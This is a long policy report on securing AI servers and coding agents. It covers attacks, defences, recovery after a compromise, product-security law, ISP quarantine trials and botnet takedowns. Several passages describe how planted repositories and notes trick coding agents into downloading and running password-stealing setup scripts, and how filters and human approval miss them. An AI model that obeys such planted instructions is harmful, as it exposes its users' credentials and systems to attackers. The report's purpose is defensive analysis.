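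The agencies go much further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gives individuals the same advice. That advice rules out much of what people want from OpenClaw, such as handling their email.

Written rules are a weak alternative to permissions. The NCSC notes that an agent may lose important instructions during a long task, when its software compresses earlier text, and advises against relying on prompting alone. Filters that look for malicious instructions can also fail. In the study by Spira and colleagues, one set of planted notes openly ordered AI agents to run a command, and no coding tool refused because of the notes' content. A filter looking for orders to an AI would have missed the notes for the fake setup check, which contained none.

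The agencies base their advice mostly on judgement. The Australian guidance recommends dozens of measures without giving success rates, and says that gaps in current testing methods make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". This is a good reason to prefer measures that still work when an attacker manipulates the model, such as using a firewall or withholding permissions.

### Checking downloads and approving commands

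Spira and colleagues suggest that coding tools should always search for a project before downloading it. They report that in one set of 1,381 answers from Cursor CLI, 500 gave a wrong address, and 438 of those came from runs without a search. If every run had included a search and had the same error rate as those that did, there would have been about 91 wrong addresses.

The improvement might be smaller in practice, because the researchers compared runs in which the agent chose whether to search. They proposed making the search compulsory but did not report testing this. A search can also fail when several projects share a name. Gemini 3 Flash searched every time for a project called antigravity-manager and still gave the wrong address in 55% of runs.

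They also propose changes to the platforms. GitHub could forbid a project name that someone else already uses, or reserve the addresses that models are likely to invent. Requiring unique names would be disruptive, since developers routinely keep copies of other people's projects under the original name.

Until tools enforce such checks, the user can find the project's official website and compare the owner's account name listed there with the one the agent has chosen. A second check uses the file's fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents that changes whenever the file does. If an organisation records the fingerprint of a version it has reviewed, its agents can refuse anything else. This would have caught the altered Cline release, which came from the real publisher and would have passed a check of the owner. But a matching fingerprint only proves that the file is the one somebody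 reviewed, so it doesn't protect against anything the review missed.

Human approval is the last barrier before a command runs. The Australian guidance says that the operator, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval, and its examples include deleting critical records and making outgoing connections. Some products weaken this protection by default. Cline automatically approved commands that run Python programs, and the planted setup check was a Python program.

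A person can also approve the wrong thing. Someone who saw only the command to run the planted setup check had little reason to refuse it. Spira and colleagues doubt that people will keep reviewing increasingly independent agents. People would at least have time to read what they approve if agents asked for approval only before actions that are hard to undo or that run newly downloaded code. The NCSC also suggests running early experiments during office hours, when someone is there to intervene.

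### Which measures stop which attack?

The table applies these measures to three attacks: the ShadowRay 2.0 campaign, a planted project that steals passwords, and strangers' free use of an open model server. The entries are deductions from how each attack worked, not results of trials.

| Measure | ShadowRay 2.0 | Planted repository | Open model server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Reveals the open cluster | No effect | Reveals the open server |
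| Private address | Stops it | No effect | Stops it |
| Authentication | Stops it, if switched on | No effect; the agent works for its real user | Stops it |
| Updates alone | No effect; Ray's tokens are off by default | No effect | No effect |
| Short-lived credentials | Limit the use of stolen passwords | Limit the use of stolen passwords | No effect |
| Network separation | Keeps intruders from other systems | Keeps the script from other systems | No effect |
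| Outbound filtering | Blocks the mining; blocks the malware download unless the list allows GitLab or GitHub | Blocks the upload of passwords, but not the download if the list allows GitHub | No effect |
| Monitoring | Can reveal the miner | Can reveal the upload, too late to save the passwords | Can reveal the extra load |
| Isolated machine | Protects data kept elsewhere, but not the processors | Protects the user's own files and passwords | No effect |
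| Checking owner and fingerprint | No effect | Stops it, if the check is right | No effect |
| Human approval of agents' commands | No effect | Stops it only if the person examines the script | No effect |

An organisation that runs only model servers can get most of the benefit by keeping them on private addresses and requiring logins, which cost little. One that also uses coding agents needs separate defences for them. The best place to start is an isolated machine with outbound filtering, because neither measure depends on the agent or its user noticing an attempt to trick them.

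### Recovering from a compromise

The operator should first disconnect the machine from the network but leave it running if possible. Switching it off erases its memory, which may hold the only copy of malware that deletes its own file, as Mirai did. If the machine is attacking others and nobody can disconnect it quickly, switching it off is better than waiting. A Ray operator has to isolate the whole cluster, because the attackers' job ran on every working machine. For an agent, the NCSC advises cutting both its network access and its connection to the model, because stopping the program may not be enough.

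The operator should next copy the disks, memory and logs, including agent transcripts and a cluster's job history, before cleaning anything. Ray's job history recorded the attackers' jobs and the remote connections they opened. In the gateway case, Darktrace had network records but no logs from the machine itself, so it could not confirm how the attacker got in or started the miner. Logs are of little use as evidence if the intruder could edit them, and the Australian guidance recommends keeping them where agents have no write access.

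Rebuilding a compromised machine from a clean copy is safer than deleting the malware. The ShadowRay 2.0 attackers left several ways back in, including commands that ran whenever a user logged in, so an operator who missed one would still have an intruder. The clean copy must date from before the break-in, and the operator has to close the opening the attackers used before reconnecting the machine. The operator also needs to check an agent's saved settings, memory and skills, because restoring them from a backup can bring back the attacker's instructions.

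The operator must then replace every credential the system held, working from a different, clean machine. On the Ray clusters, passwords and cloud keys were in configuration files, program code and the settings of running programs, so a list of officially stored passwords would have been incomplete. The operator must also make sure each old key stops working, as Cline's mistake shows.

Replacing keys doesn't remove accounts that an intruder has created. The day after the gateway began mining, someone used a long-term key belonging to the same Amazon customer to try to reach AI models and create a new user with a meaningless name. Darktrace could not prove a link between the two events. An operator who dealt only with the miner could easily have missed the use of the key.

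Finally, the operator should warn everyone who may be affected, whether or not the law requires it, including customers whose data or prompts passed through the system, organisations whose systems the stolen credentials could open, and anyone the machine attacked. Victims may notice an attack before the operator does, but they need to know whom to contact to report it. The NCSC therefore encourages operators to make their agents easy to identify, for example by using internet addresses that anyone can trace to the operator.

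## Which product security laws and standards apply?

Product security laws put duties on the company that makes or sells a product, because owners often cannot fix a faulty device and bear little of the harm it does to others. The EU has the broadest law. Since September 2026, companies that sell connected products there must report flaws that attackers are exploiting. From December 2027, they must also design their products securely and supply updates. The UK has a narrower law for consumer devices, and US federal measures for them are mostly voluntary. None of these laws requires a hobbyist to secure a free model server running at home.

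Makers often say that a product follows a standard, a detailed technical document that companies may choose to use. The EU can give a standard legal weight by listing it in its Official Journal as a "harmonised standard". Authorities then presume that a product built to the standard meets the matching part of the law. Following an unlisted standard may be good evidence of care, but it creates no such presumption.

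| Rule | What it covers | Legal force | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 303 645 | Consumer devices | Voluntary standard | First published in 2020 |
| UK product security law | Consumer devices | Binding | In force since 29 April 2024 |
| EU radio equipment rule | Wireless products that can connect to the internet | Binding | In force since 1 August 2025 |
| EN 18031 | The same wireless products | Harmonised standard, with restrictions | Listed in January 2025 |
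| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Connected devices and installed software | Binding | Reporting since 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI systems | Binding | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | AI models and systems | Voluntary standard | Published in December 2025 |
| NIST IR 8425 | Consumer devices | Voluntary guidance | Published in 2022 |
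| US Cyber Trust Mark | Consumer wireless devices | Voluntary label | Still in preparation in April 2026 |

### Rules for connected devices

The European standards organisation ETSI wrote EN 303 645 for products such as cameras, televisions and smart speakers. Its first three groups of provisions address the weaknesses that let Mirai spread and kept devices vulnerable afterwards. Devices must not share a default password, the maker must give people a way to report flaws, and the software must receive updates. Later provisions include storing secret keys safely and closing network ports the device doesn't need.

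The UK made part of this standard binding through the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022. Each device needs its own password or one that the user chooses. The maker must publish a contact for reporting flaws and state how long it will supply security updates. A maker that breaks these rules can face a fine of up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. But the law sets no minimum update period, so a maker can meet the update requirement by stating that it will supply updates for one year.

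The UK rule concerns passwords, so it probably would not have prohibited the shared encryption key in Unitree's robots. The full ETSI standard would have, because it bars manufacturers from writing such secrets into a device's software.

The EU's radio equipment rule is unusual because it protects other people as well as the buyer. A wireless product that can connect to the internet must not harm the network or misuse its resources in a way that seriously degrades service. The first part of EN 18031 sets out how to meet this requirement, including provisions on access control and secure updates. When the EU listed the standard, it withheld the presumption of compliance from products that let the owner skip setting a password, so their makers need an outside body to assess them. The rule does not cover products without a radio, such as a camera that connects only by cable.

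In the US, NIST IR 8425 describes what a secure consumer device should be able to do, such as restrict access and accept updates. It covers the whole product, including any phone app or cloud service the device relies on. No general federal law makes it binding, although California has required connected devices to have reasonable security features since 2020.

The Cyber Trust Mark is meant to show shoppers which products meet criteria based on the NIST work. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted the programme in March 2024, but two of the companies chosen to run it have since withdrawn. CTIA Certification, one of the label issuers, left in August 2025, FCC records show. UL Solutions, the lead administrator, left that December after the FCC's chairman examined its connections to China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Picks ioXt Alliance to Head Cyber Trust Mark Program*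 (2026). On 13 April 2026 the FCC (2026) replaced UL Solutions with the ioXt Alliance, which still had to finish setting the programme up.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network. The EU's legal database marks the act as changed since publication, but its timetable still stands. Reporting duties begin on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027, according to a September 2026 summary by the law firm Orrick, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*.

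From that date, a product must come with secure default settings and without known exploitable vulnerabilities. It must keep out unauthorised users, for example with a login. Where applicable, it must install security updates automatically unless the user opts out. It must also limit its harm to services on other devices and networks. A camera that attackers can easily use to flood other systems with traffic could therefore break the law even if it works well for its owner.

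How these requirements apply depends on the maker's own risk assessment, which must consider reasonably foreseeable uses of the product as well as intended ones. This favours the critics in the dispute over Ray, whose maintainers tell users to keep it on a controlled network. If the act applied to Ray, its maker would struggle to argue after two attack campaigns that exposure to the internet was unforeseeable.

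The maker must deal with vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter. A product that people normally keep for longer than five years needs longer support. Security updates are generally free, and each one must stay available for at least ten years. Before they pay, buyers must be able to see the month and year in which support ends.

The reporting duty covers two kinds of event. One is an "actively exploited vulnerability", meaning a flaw that a malicious actor has reliably been shown to have used on someone's system without permission. The other is a severe security incident, which includes anything that could lead to malicious code running in the product or on a user's network. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the deadlines:

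| | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or other corrective measure | Within one month of the 72-hour notification |

Manufacturers send these reports through a single online platform, which was live by mid-September, according to Markovic's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). The platform passes each report to ENISA and the relevant national response teams. In exceptional cases, the first team to receive a report can delay sharing it, which limits how many offices hold details of a flaw that has no patch yet. Manufacturers must also tell affected users how to protect themselves.

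The altered Cline release in February 2026 happened before this duty applied. A similar case today would probably count as a severe incident if the maker sold its product in the EU, because whoever held the publishing key could release real malware.

The Commission published its final guidance on the act on 27 July 2026. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, manufacturers need not report exploitation they already knew about before 11 September. Anyscale responded publicly in August to news that attackers were exploiting the browser flaw in Ray, so it would not have had to report that flaw even if the act covered Ray.

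A manufacturer that breaks the main requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities can also have a product withdrawn or recalled. A separate EU directive on defective products makes manufacturers liable for certain damage without proof of fault, including damage caused by a lack of security updates. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim under it, so a company can't use it to recover losses when a botnet floods its website.

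### Rules written for AI

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour or output by exploiting weaknesses. It covers attacks that ordinary security rules tend to leave out, such as tampering with training data or writing inputs that make a model fail. It applies only to high-risk systems, a legal category that depends mostly on what the AI is for. The category includes AI systems that sort job applications, but normally not general coding assistants, even if they could infect many computers.

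These duties were to begin in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. A high-risk product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements, and whose EU declaration of conformity demonstrates the necessary level of protection, also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of the AI Act's Article 15.

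ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also called EN 304 223, covers more than high-risk uses. It addresses risks such as poisoned training data and indirect prompt injection, for example through a web page, according to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* reported that the standard's predecessor had 13 main principles and 72 more detailed ones, covering a system from design to retirement.

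EN 304 223 is less binding than its official label, "European Standard", suggests. It builds on earlier guidance from the UK and US governments, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. The catalogue entry from EVS, the Estonian standards body, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no related EU directive or regulation. A company can use the standard as a checklist or write it into a contract, but following it does not create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act or the Cyber Resilience Act.

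NIST's guidance on AI is also voluntary. In August 2025 it announced a project to adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI systems, with separate versions for single agents and for groups of agents. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked companies and researchers for information on securing agents. A customer could write a contract that requires following the resulting guidance, and a regulator could adopt it, as the FCC did with NIST's criteria for consumer devices.

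### Four cases

Whether the Cyber Resilience Act covers a piece of software depends mainly on where it runs. Under the Commission's final guidance, the Act covers software that the user installs, but not software that the user only accesses remotely, such as an ordinary website, unless it supports the functions of a covered product. The Act covers free and open-source software only if someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity. These rules give very different results for four typical AI systems.

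| System | Who has duties | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| A home robot | The manufacturer, with checks by the importer and shop | Robots already sold before December 2027 are mostly outside the EU design rules |
| A free model server run by a hobbyist | Not the hobbyist; the software's publisher, if it makes money from the program | Nobody has to secure the running server |
| An agent sold as a desktop program | The company that sells it, under the Cyber Resilience Act | It is unclear how far the company must prevent prompt injection |
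| A model offered only as a cloud service | The provider, under EU network security law if it is large enough, and under the AI Act in some cases | The Cyber Resilience Act does not apply, and theft of a customer's key may break no rule on the provider |

The home robot's manufacturer already has to meet the EU radio rule and the UK's three requirements, and it must report exploited flaws in the EU. The main design duties will apply to each robot it first supplies to the EU market from 11 December 2027, even if it designed the model years earlier. An importer that sells the robot under its own brand takes on the manufacturer's duties, which could help when the original maker of a cheap product is hard to identify or sue.

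The act also lists "important" products that need stricter assessment, including routers, security cameras and general-purpose voice assistants for the home. The list does not name robots, but a robot whose core function is to patrol a house with a camera might still count as a home security product. A robot vacuum cleaner probably would not.

A hobbyist who installs a free model server for private use has not placed a product on the market. The act also does not cover someone who writes and publishes such a program without monetising it, according to ORC WG's *Open source projects* (2025), a draft set of answers from an open-source working group. The act may apply if the publisher uses the free program to sell other services, because it can treat that as a commercial activity.

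Suppose a company of that kind publishes a model server that works like Ollama. Accepting only local connections by default might satisfy the requirement for secure default settings. The requirement to control access is harder to meet, because the server has no login to protect it once the user opens it to the network. The company would need to explain in its risk assessment why a login was unnecessary, and the many Ollama servers already open to strangers would make that difficult.

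Old software versions create another gap. An earlier draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) treated every copy of a version as placed on the market on the day the company first offered it, and minor updates did not change that date. On this reading, a program first offered in November 2027 could gain new users for years without meeting the design rules. An update that brings unforeseen security risks, such as by adding a new way to reach the program from outside, could end the exemption. AI software changes quickly, so few programs are likely to stay exempt for long.

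The user installs a desktop agent, so the company that sells it is a manufacturer under the act. If the agent cannot work without a remote model that the same company developed, the company must secure that model too. If the agent sends requests to another company's model, the act does not cover that service. The UK's law on consumer devices does not apply to software sold by itself.

Prompt injection makes it unclear whether an AI agent can comply with the act. The act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, which seems broad enough to include prompt injection. A product must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale, but nobody knows how to make an agent immune to every malicious instruction. Read strictly, the act would ban nearly all agents that read outside material. A regulator is more likely to ask whether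 the company limited the damage, for example by turning on a sandbox by default. Until regulators or courts decide, companies can keep arguing, as several did to Spira and colleagues, that such attacks are someone else's responsibility.

Add-on marketplaces have a further exemption. Hosting software on an open repository does not by itself count as supplying it, so a site like ClawHub may have no duty under the act to check the skills that strangers upload. It would have a distributor's duties only if it supplied those skills as part of a commercial activity.

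The EU's Cyber Resilience Act normally doesn't apply to a cloud-only model, because customers send requests to the model but never install it. The EU's NIS2 directive requires medium-sized and larger cloud providers to manage security risks to their own networks. The AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models, and its Article 15 applies to any high-risk system built on the model. A small provider of an ordinary model may fall outside all of these rules. None of them determines who pays the bill when a thief uses a customer's stolen key.

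The same model can become part of a covered product. If a manufacturer develops a cloud model to interpret spoken commands for its robot, and the robot cannot follow those commands without the model, the manufacturer must secure the cloud part as well. Whether a model is covered therefore depends on how a company sells it as well as on what it can do.

### Do companies comply?

There is little evidence yet about the effects of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Its reporting duty is less than three months old, and the Commission has until September 2028 to assess how well the reporting platform works. The act also provides for "sweeps", in which national authorities check many products of one type at the same time and may buy them under a false identity. The results should eventually be better evidence of compliance than manufacturers' own declarations.

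Surveys from before the UK law suggest that makers were slow to act voluntarily. The consultancy Copper Horse, working for the IoT Security Foundation, checked several hundred makers of consumer devices and found that about one in ten had a public way to report flaws in 2018, and just over a quarter did in 2022. Providing one is among the cheapest measures in EN 303 645, since it requires little more than a web page and someone to read the messages. The surveys did not cover passwords or updates, which matter more for preventing botnets.

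A product can also pass a test before sale and still be insecure, because the test would probably miss malicious code that loads only later. Google's certification tests missed such code in Videostrong's television boxes. The Cyber Resilience Act helps by requiring manufacturers to correct products that they later find do not comply. This duty helps less when the manufacturer planted the backdoor itself, although authorities could still order shops and importers to stop selling the product.

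Fermigier (2026) reported on 13 September 2026 that the EU had not yet listed a harmonised standard for the Cyber Resilience Act. Most manufacturers can still assess their own products, but makers of routers, home security cameras and voice assistants can normally do so only if they fully follow a harmonised standard or an equivalent that the EU recognises. Otherwise they need an outside assessor, and Addleshaw Goddard advises booking one early because there are few.

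### Objections and replies

Compliance costs burden small companies the most. If testing and paperwork cost €50,000 for one product, a company that sells a million cameras pays 5 cents per camera, while one that sells 1,000 robots pays €50 per robot. This gives the larger company an advantage even if its products are no safer.

The EU has partly reduced this burden. Small firms cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline, though they still have to report. An EU-funded project offers free tools for listing a product's software components and preparing its documents, according to Loungou's *Eclipse Foundation Releases Free Toolkit to Help SMEs Prepare* (2026). The final guidance also made it less likely that a routine security fix would count as a new product and need a new assessment, as manufacturers had feared. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, welcomed this change in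 the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*. These steps mostly reduce paperwork. Companies still have to pay for the required measures that make a product harder to hijack, such as adding a login or running an update service for five years.

Open-source developers objected to the first version of the act in 2022 because its vague definition of "commercial activity" could have made volunteers liable as manufacturers. Fermigier concludes that the final text and the July guidance spare individual contributors and projects that nobody monetises. "Stewards", organisations that give long-term support to open-source software intended for commercial use, have lighter duties. They must have a security policy, cooperate with authorities and report some events, but they cannot be fined under the act.

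The act instead puts more responsibility on companies that build free software into their products. They must check each component, fix its flaws in their own product and normally report those flaws to the maintainer. If a component has no maintainer, as would be the case with the discontinued web server Boa, they need not tell anyone but must still deal with the flaw. This works well for components inside a paid product, but it doesn't help people who download an unmonetised model server directly from volunteers, because no company is responsible for checking and fixing it.

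Unsupported devices are the hardest problem to solve. Most of the act does not apply to products placed on the market before 11 December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies them later. Even under the new rules, a router first sold that month with the minimum five years of support could stop receiving updates in December 2032. Attackers keep using flaws for far longer than five years, as Evooo1Bot's operators did.

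The reporting duty covers old products, including those the maker no longer supports, as Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains. But the duty to fix flaws ends with the support period. An owner might therefore learn that attackers are exploiting a router and that no update is coming. The warning is still useful because the owner can replace or disconnect the router.

Requiring manufacturers to update products forever would be expensive, and some will go out of business. Under the act, a manufacturer that closes must warn the authorities beforehand and, as far as possible, its users, but no one else has to take over the updates.

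## What can network operators, hosting companies and police do?

Internet providers, hosting companies and police can act against a botnet without waiting for every owner to fix their machine. A provider can restrict an infected customer's connection, a hosting company can switch off a hijacked server, and police can seize the servers that control a botnet. In a controlled trial, restricting customers' connections led to the cleanup of more Mirai infections than taking no action. Switching off servers and accounts often works only briefly, because attackers open new ones and the vulnerable machines stay online.

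### Three standards for networks

Every internet packet carries a sender's address, but some machines can insert a false one. Attackers use this to enlarge their floods by sending short requests to public servers under the victim's address, which makes the servers send much longer replies to the victim. Ferguson and Senie (2000), in *Network Ingress Filtering*, describe a remedy known to network engineers as BCP 38. A provider knows which addresses it has assigned to each customer, so it can drop any outgoing packet that carries a different one.

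BCP 38 blocks only packets with forged source addresses, so it doesn't stop floods from genuine addresses, such as Aisuru's, or an intruder who mines cryptocurrency on an AI server. A provider also gains little by adopting it, because it mainly protects other networks. Shadowserver, a non-profit organisation, sends free security reports to network owners, and its *Network Reporting* lists a daily report on whether a network lets forged packets out.

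*Manufacturer Usage Description Specification* (Lear, Droms and Romascanu, 2019) describes a way to restrict what a device can contact. The device gives the network a web address where its manufacturer has published a list of the connections it needs. The network fetches the list and blocks all others. A security camera might need to reach only its maker's video service, an update server and a time server. If Mirai infected such a camera, the network would block its probes to random addresses and its attack traffic.

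This only works if the manufacturer writes an honest list and the customer's router can enforce it. Videostrong, which planted a backdoor in its own television boxes, could have included the backdoor's control servers on its list.

The method also fails for an agent that must browse the web, because its maker would have to list almost every website. Lear and colleagues similarly exclude general-purpose computers because no manufacturer can predict what their owners will connect to. An agent with a narrow job is easier to restrict, but its operator is usually better placed than its maker to write the list.

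RFC 6561, a guide by Livingood and colleagues, covers machines that are already infected. It recommends that internet providers detect bots on their networks, notify the affected customers and help them remove the infection. It also discusses customers who refuse to clean up their machines, and the privacy problems of looking for infections. Its recommendations are voluntary.

One way to notify a customer is a "walled garden", a restricted connection that shows a warning when the customer tries to browse. A leaky walled garden blocks only known malicious destinations, while a strict one blocks everything except a short list of approved sites. RFC 6561 describes several notification methods but offers little evidence on which work.

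### Does it help to tell the owner?

Çetin and colleagues tested two of these methods with a European provider that had several million customers. Shadowserver sent the provider daily reports of IP addresses with Mirai infections. Between November 2017 and April 2018, the researchers randomly divided newly reported customers into three groups. One group received an email with cleaning instructions. Another received the instructions and was placed in a strict walled garden, which allowed access to only 41 sites, including webmail, online banking and antivirus tools. The third, a control group, received no notice for 14 days.

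The table also includes three groups that the researchers observed but did not assign at random. The researchers counted customers as clean only if no sign of Mirai reappeared in the 21 days after the two-week test.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median length of infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Randomly assigned** | | | |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
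| Walled garden, improved instructions | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| **Observed only** | | | |
| Walled garden, original instructions | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |
| Cheaper brand, no notice | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| Business customers, no notice | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

Email made no measurable difference. When the researchers later interviewed 16 customers from that group, only half remembered receiving the message.

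The walled garden raised the share of customers who were clean within two weeks by 18 percentage points, from about 74% in the control group to about 92%. The groups were small, so the true benefit could be quite a bit larger or smaller, but the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.036). A strict walled garden also stops most attack traffic at once, before the customer has cleaned anything.

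The control group's rate was probably high at least partly because people often switch off or unplug their devices, and Mirai disappears when a device restarts. Business customers may do this less often, which would explain their lower rate.

The low reinfection rate is harder to explain. In the researchers' laboratory, six of seven vulnerable devices caught Mirai again within an hour of a restart, and a router caught it in less than two minutes. Yet of the 97 customers who received the original instructions, only 5 showed signs of another infection over the next five months. About 40% of quarantined customers said they had disconnected a device, which would help. But most customers in the control group also stayed clean for at least three weeks, and the researchers found no satisfactory explanation.

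Many customers misunderstood the problem. About a third of those in quarantine ran a virus scanner on their computer, which cannot remove Mirai from a camera. *Am I Infected?* (2025) reports that Bouwmeester, Turcios Rodriguez and colleagues later watched 17 customers try to clean infected devices, and that only four completed every step.

Quarantine also causes problems for customers and providers. Nearly half of the quarantined customers called the help desk, and 22 of 137 said they could not work, some because they ran small businesses from home. Six threatened to cancel their contracts. The provider pays for the help desk calls and risks losing customers, while most of the benefit goes to others, so Çetin and colleagues suggest that governments may have to make providers liable.

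Later work has looked for ways to reach owners without cutting off their connections. In Japan, the government, a research institute and internet providers look for vulnerable devices and notify their owners. *Am I Infected?* describes a website where people can check their connection, whichever provider they use. Such a site reaches only people who think to visit it, and most owners of infected devices have no reason to.

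National computer security response teams can also pass warnings to the owners of vulnerable systems. *Don't Get Hijacked* (2024) describes three rounds of notices about a flaw that let strangers alter internet domain records. One round went to 168 national teams, with a link to a page where each could compare its progress with the others'. By the end, owners had fixed 98% of the vulnerable domains but only 54% of the vulnerable name servers. Every country with vulnerable systems received notices, so it is unclear how many owners would have fixed the flaw without them.

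### Could notices work for AI servers?

No one appears to have published a trial of notifying the owners of exposed AI servers, and the Mirai results may not carry over. The ShadowRay 2.0 malware survives a restart, so fewer machines would be cleaned by a chance reboot. Çetin and colleagues expected lower cleanup rates for any malware that persists in this way. However, a notice about an open model server can be much more precise. A home internet provider cannot tell a customer which of ten devices has Mirai, but a scan can identify the server's address, the program and the port that the owner needs to close.

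The notice also has to reach the right person. SentinelLABS could not classify the networks of 16% to 19% of the Ollama hosts it found, depending on the method, and presents this as a barrier to finding whoever is responsible. The barrier may be lower than that suggests, because the company that supplies the connection or the server normally has a record of the customer, even when the scan data has no label for the network.

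Cloud companies could contact many of the other owners through the accounts those owners use to pay for their servers. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* found 1,847 vulnerable OpenClaw installations at DigitalOcean, Alibaba and Tencent, 74% of all those it identified.

Shadowserver already has a system for sending such notices. It sends daily reports to more than 10,000 subscribers, including 201 national response teams. Its list of reports includes Docker and Kubernetes, which many AI clusters use, but not Ollama or Ray. Some AI servers may still appear in its general report on web services.

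### What hosts and platforms can cut off

Companies whose services an attacker uses can often act faster than a court. These companies differ in what they can see and in how easily an attacker can replace the services they cut off.

| Company | What it can see | What it can cut off | How the attacker can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | The customer's account, traffic volumes and destinations | The machine, its credentials or its connection | Rent or hijack a machine elsewhere |
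| Code repository | Public files and the accounts that post them | Files and accounts | Open a new account; infected machines keep what they downloaded |
| Commercial model provider | Requests and usage, though it may not store the requests | Keys and accounts | Steal another key or use an open model |
| Publisher of an open model | Almost nothing once someone has downloaded it | Its own future downloads | Keep using the copy |

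A cloud host can switch off one machine, while a home internet provider usually has to restrict the whole household. The provider in the Mirai trial could restrict households, so SentinelLABS is a little too pessimistic in saying that security teams often have no power to disable a server in someone's home.

Hosting companies don't always use the powers they have. *Behind the Curtain* (2025) found that many shared hosting providers, which keep many customers' websites on the same servers, do not closely monitor abuse or make customers fix problems, sometimes because they have so many customers. AI hosts may behave differently, since an hour on a graphics processor is worth much more than an hour of ordinary web hosting. But if the customer has to pay regardless of who uses the processor, the host loses nothing when an intruder mines cryptocurrency on it.

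Platforms gain more from finding an attacker's replacement accounts quickly than from deleting one account thoroughly. The ShadowRay 2.0 attackers replaced a blocked GitHub account within two hours. If a platform takes a week to find each new account and the attackers take two hours to replace it, the attackers are without an account only about 1% of the time. If the platform also takes two hours, that share rises to half.

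Some content is also hard to recognise. GitHub could remove PoeLLM's poem once somebody reported it, but scanning for malicious code would probably not have found it.

A model provider can suspend an account that someone uses for attacks. This is straightforward if the attacker opened the account. If the attacker stole a customer's key, cancelling the key also stops the customer's own programs, though the customer will probably prefer that to paying for the attacker's usage.

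None of this applies to an open model on a stranger's server. Most models on exposed Ollama servers come from a few families, such as Llama and Qwen2, and SentinelLABS argues that their publishers should do more to monitor misuse after release. Ollama's maintainers can do more than the publishers to prevent hijacking, because requiring a login by default would protect a server whichever model it runs.

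### Seizures and arrests

Police can seize a botnet's domain names and control servers, as they did in the operation against Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad on 19 March 2026. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that authorities in Canada and Germany took part and that US investigators had warrants for domains, virtual servers and other infrastructure. According to CyberScoop's *Justice Department disrupts botnet networks that hijacked 3 million devices*, the four botnets together carried out more than 300,000 denial-of-service attacks.

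On 20 May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man whom they suspect of building and running Kimwolf. He faces charges in Canada and the US, according to KrebsOnSecurity, which had publicly named him in February.

The seizures did not repair the three million devices, so Kimwolf could split into smaller botnets instead of disappearing. Very large attacks did not become rarer until the third quarter. An arrest may deter other operators, but it cannot stop people who already have the malware from using it.

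A botnet without a central server is much harder to disrupt. Sality had infected computers since at least 2003. Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, attributes its long life to its peer-to-peer design, which left police no single server to seize.

Defenders can disrupt a botnet by sinkholing it, which means redirecting its bots to machines the defenders control. On 31 August 2026, the security company CrowdStrike worked with US and European authorities to sinkhole the Sality botnet by taking control of the connections between infected computers. *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* (Martin, 2026) reports that the operation cut more than 15,000 computers off from the suspected Russian operators. CrowdStrike had to take the malware apart to learn how the computers communicated, and called the operation its most complex botnet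 takeover to date.

Those computers still have Sality on them. Most of the owners did not know their computers were part of a botnet, according to the US Department of Justice. CircleID's *International Operation Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than Two Decades* describes finding and cleaning the machines as the longer task. Three months is too short to judge whether the operators will regain control. They would first have to find a way to reach the bots again, which is harder than renting a new server.

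### Removing malware without the owner's consent

Police can also delete malware from private machines. On 12 November 2026, the US Department of Justice announced in *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) that investigators, with a court's permission, had removed the Gootloader malware from more than 100 servers, including hacked websites, and seized domain names. Criminals had used the botnet to infect other computers and sell access to ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files and demand payment.

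Gootloader has infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018, so the removal reached only a small fraction of them. Those servers were disproportionately important, though, because the operators used hacked websites to spread the malware. Shadowserver worked with internet providers and response teams to find and notify other victims.

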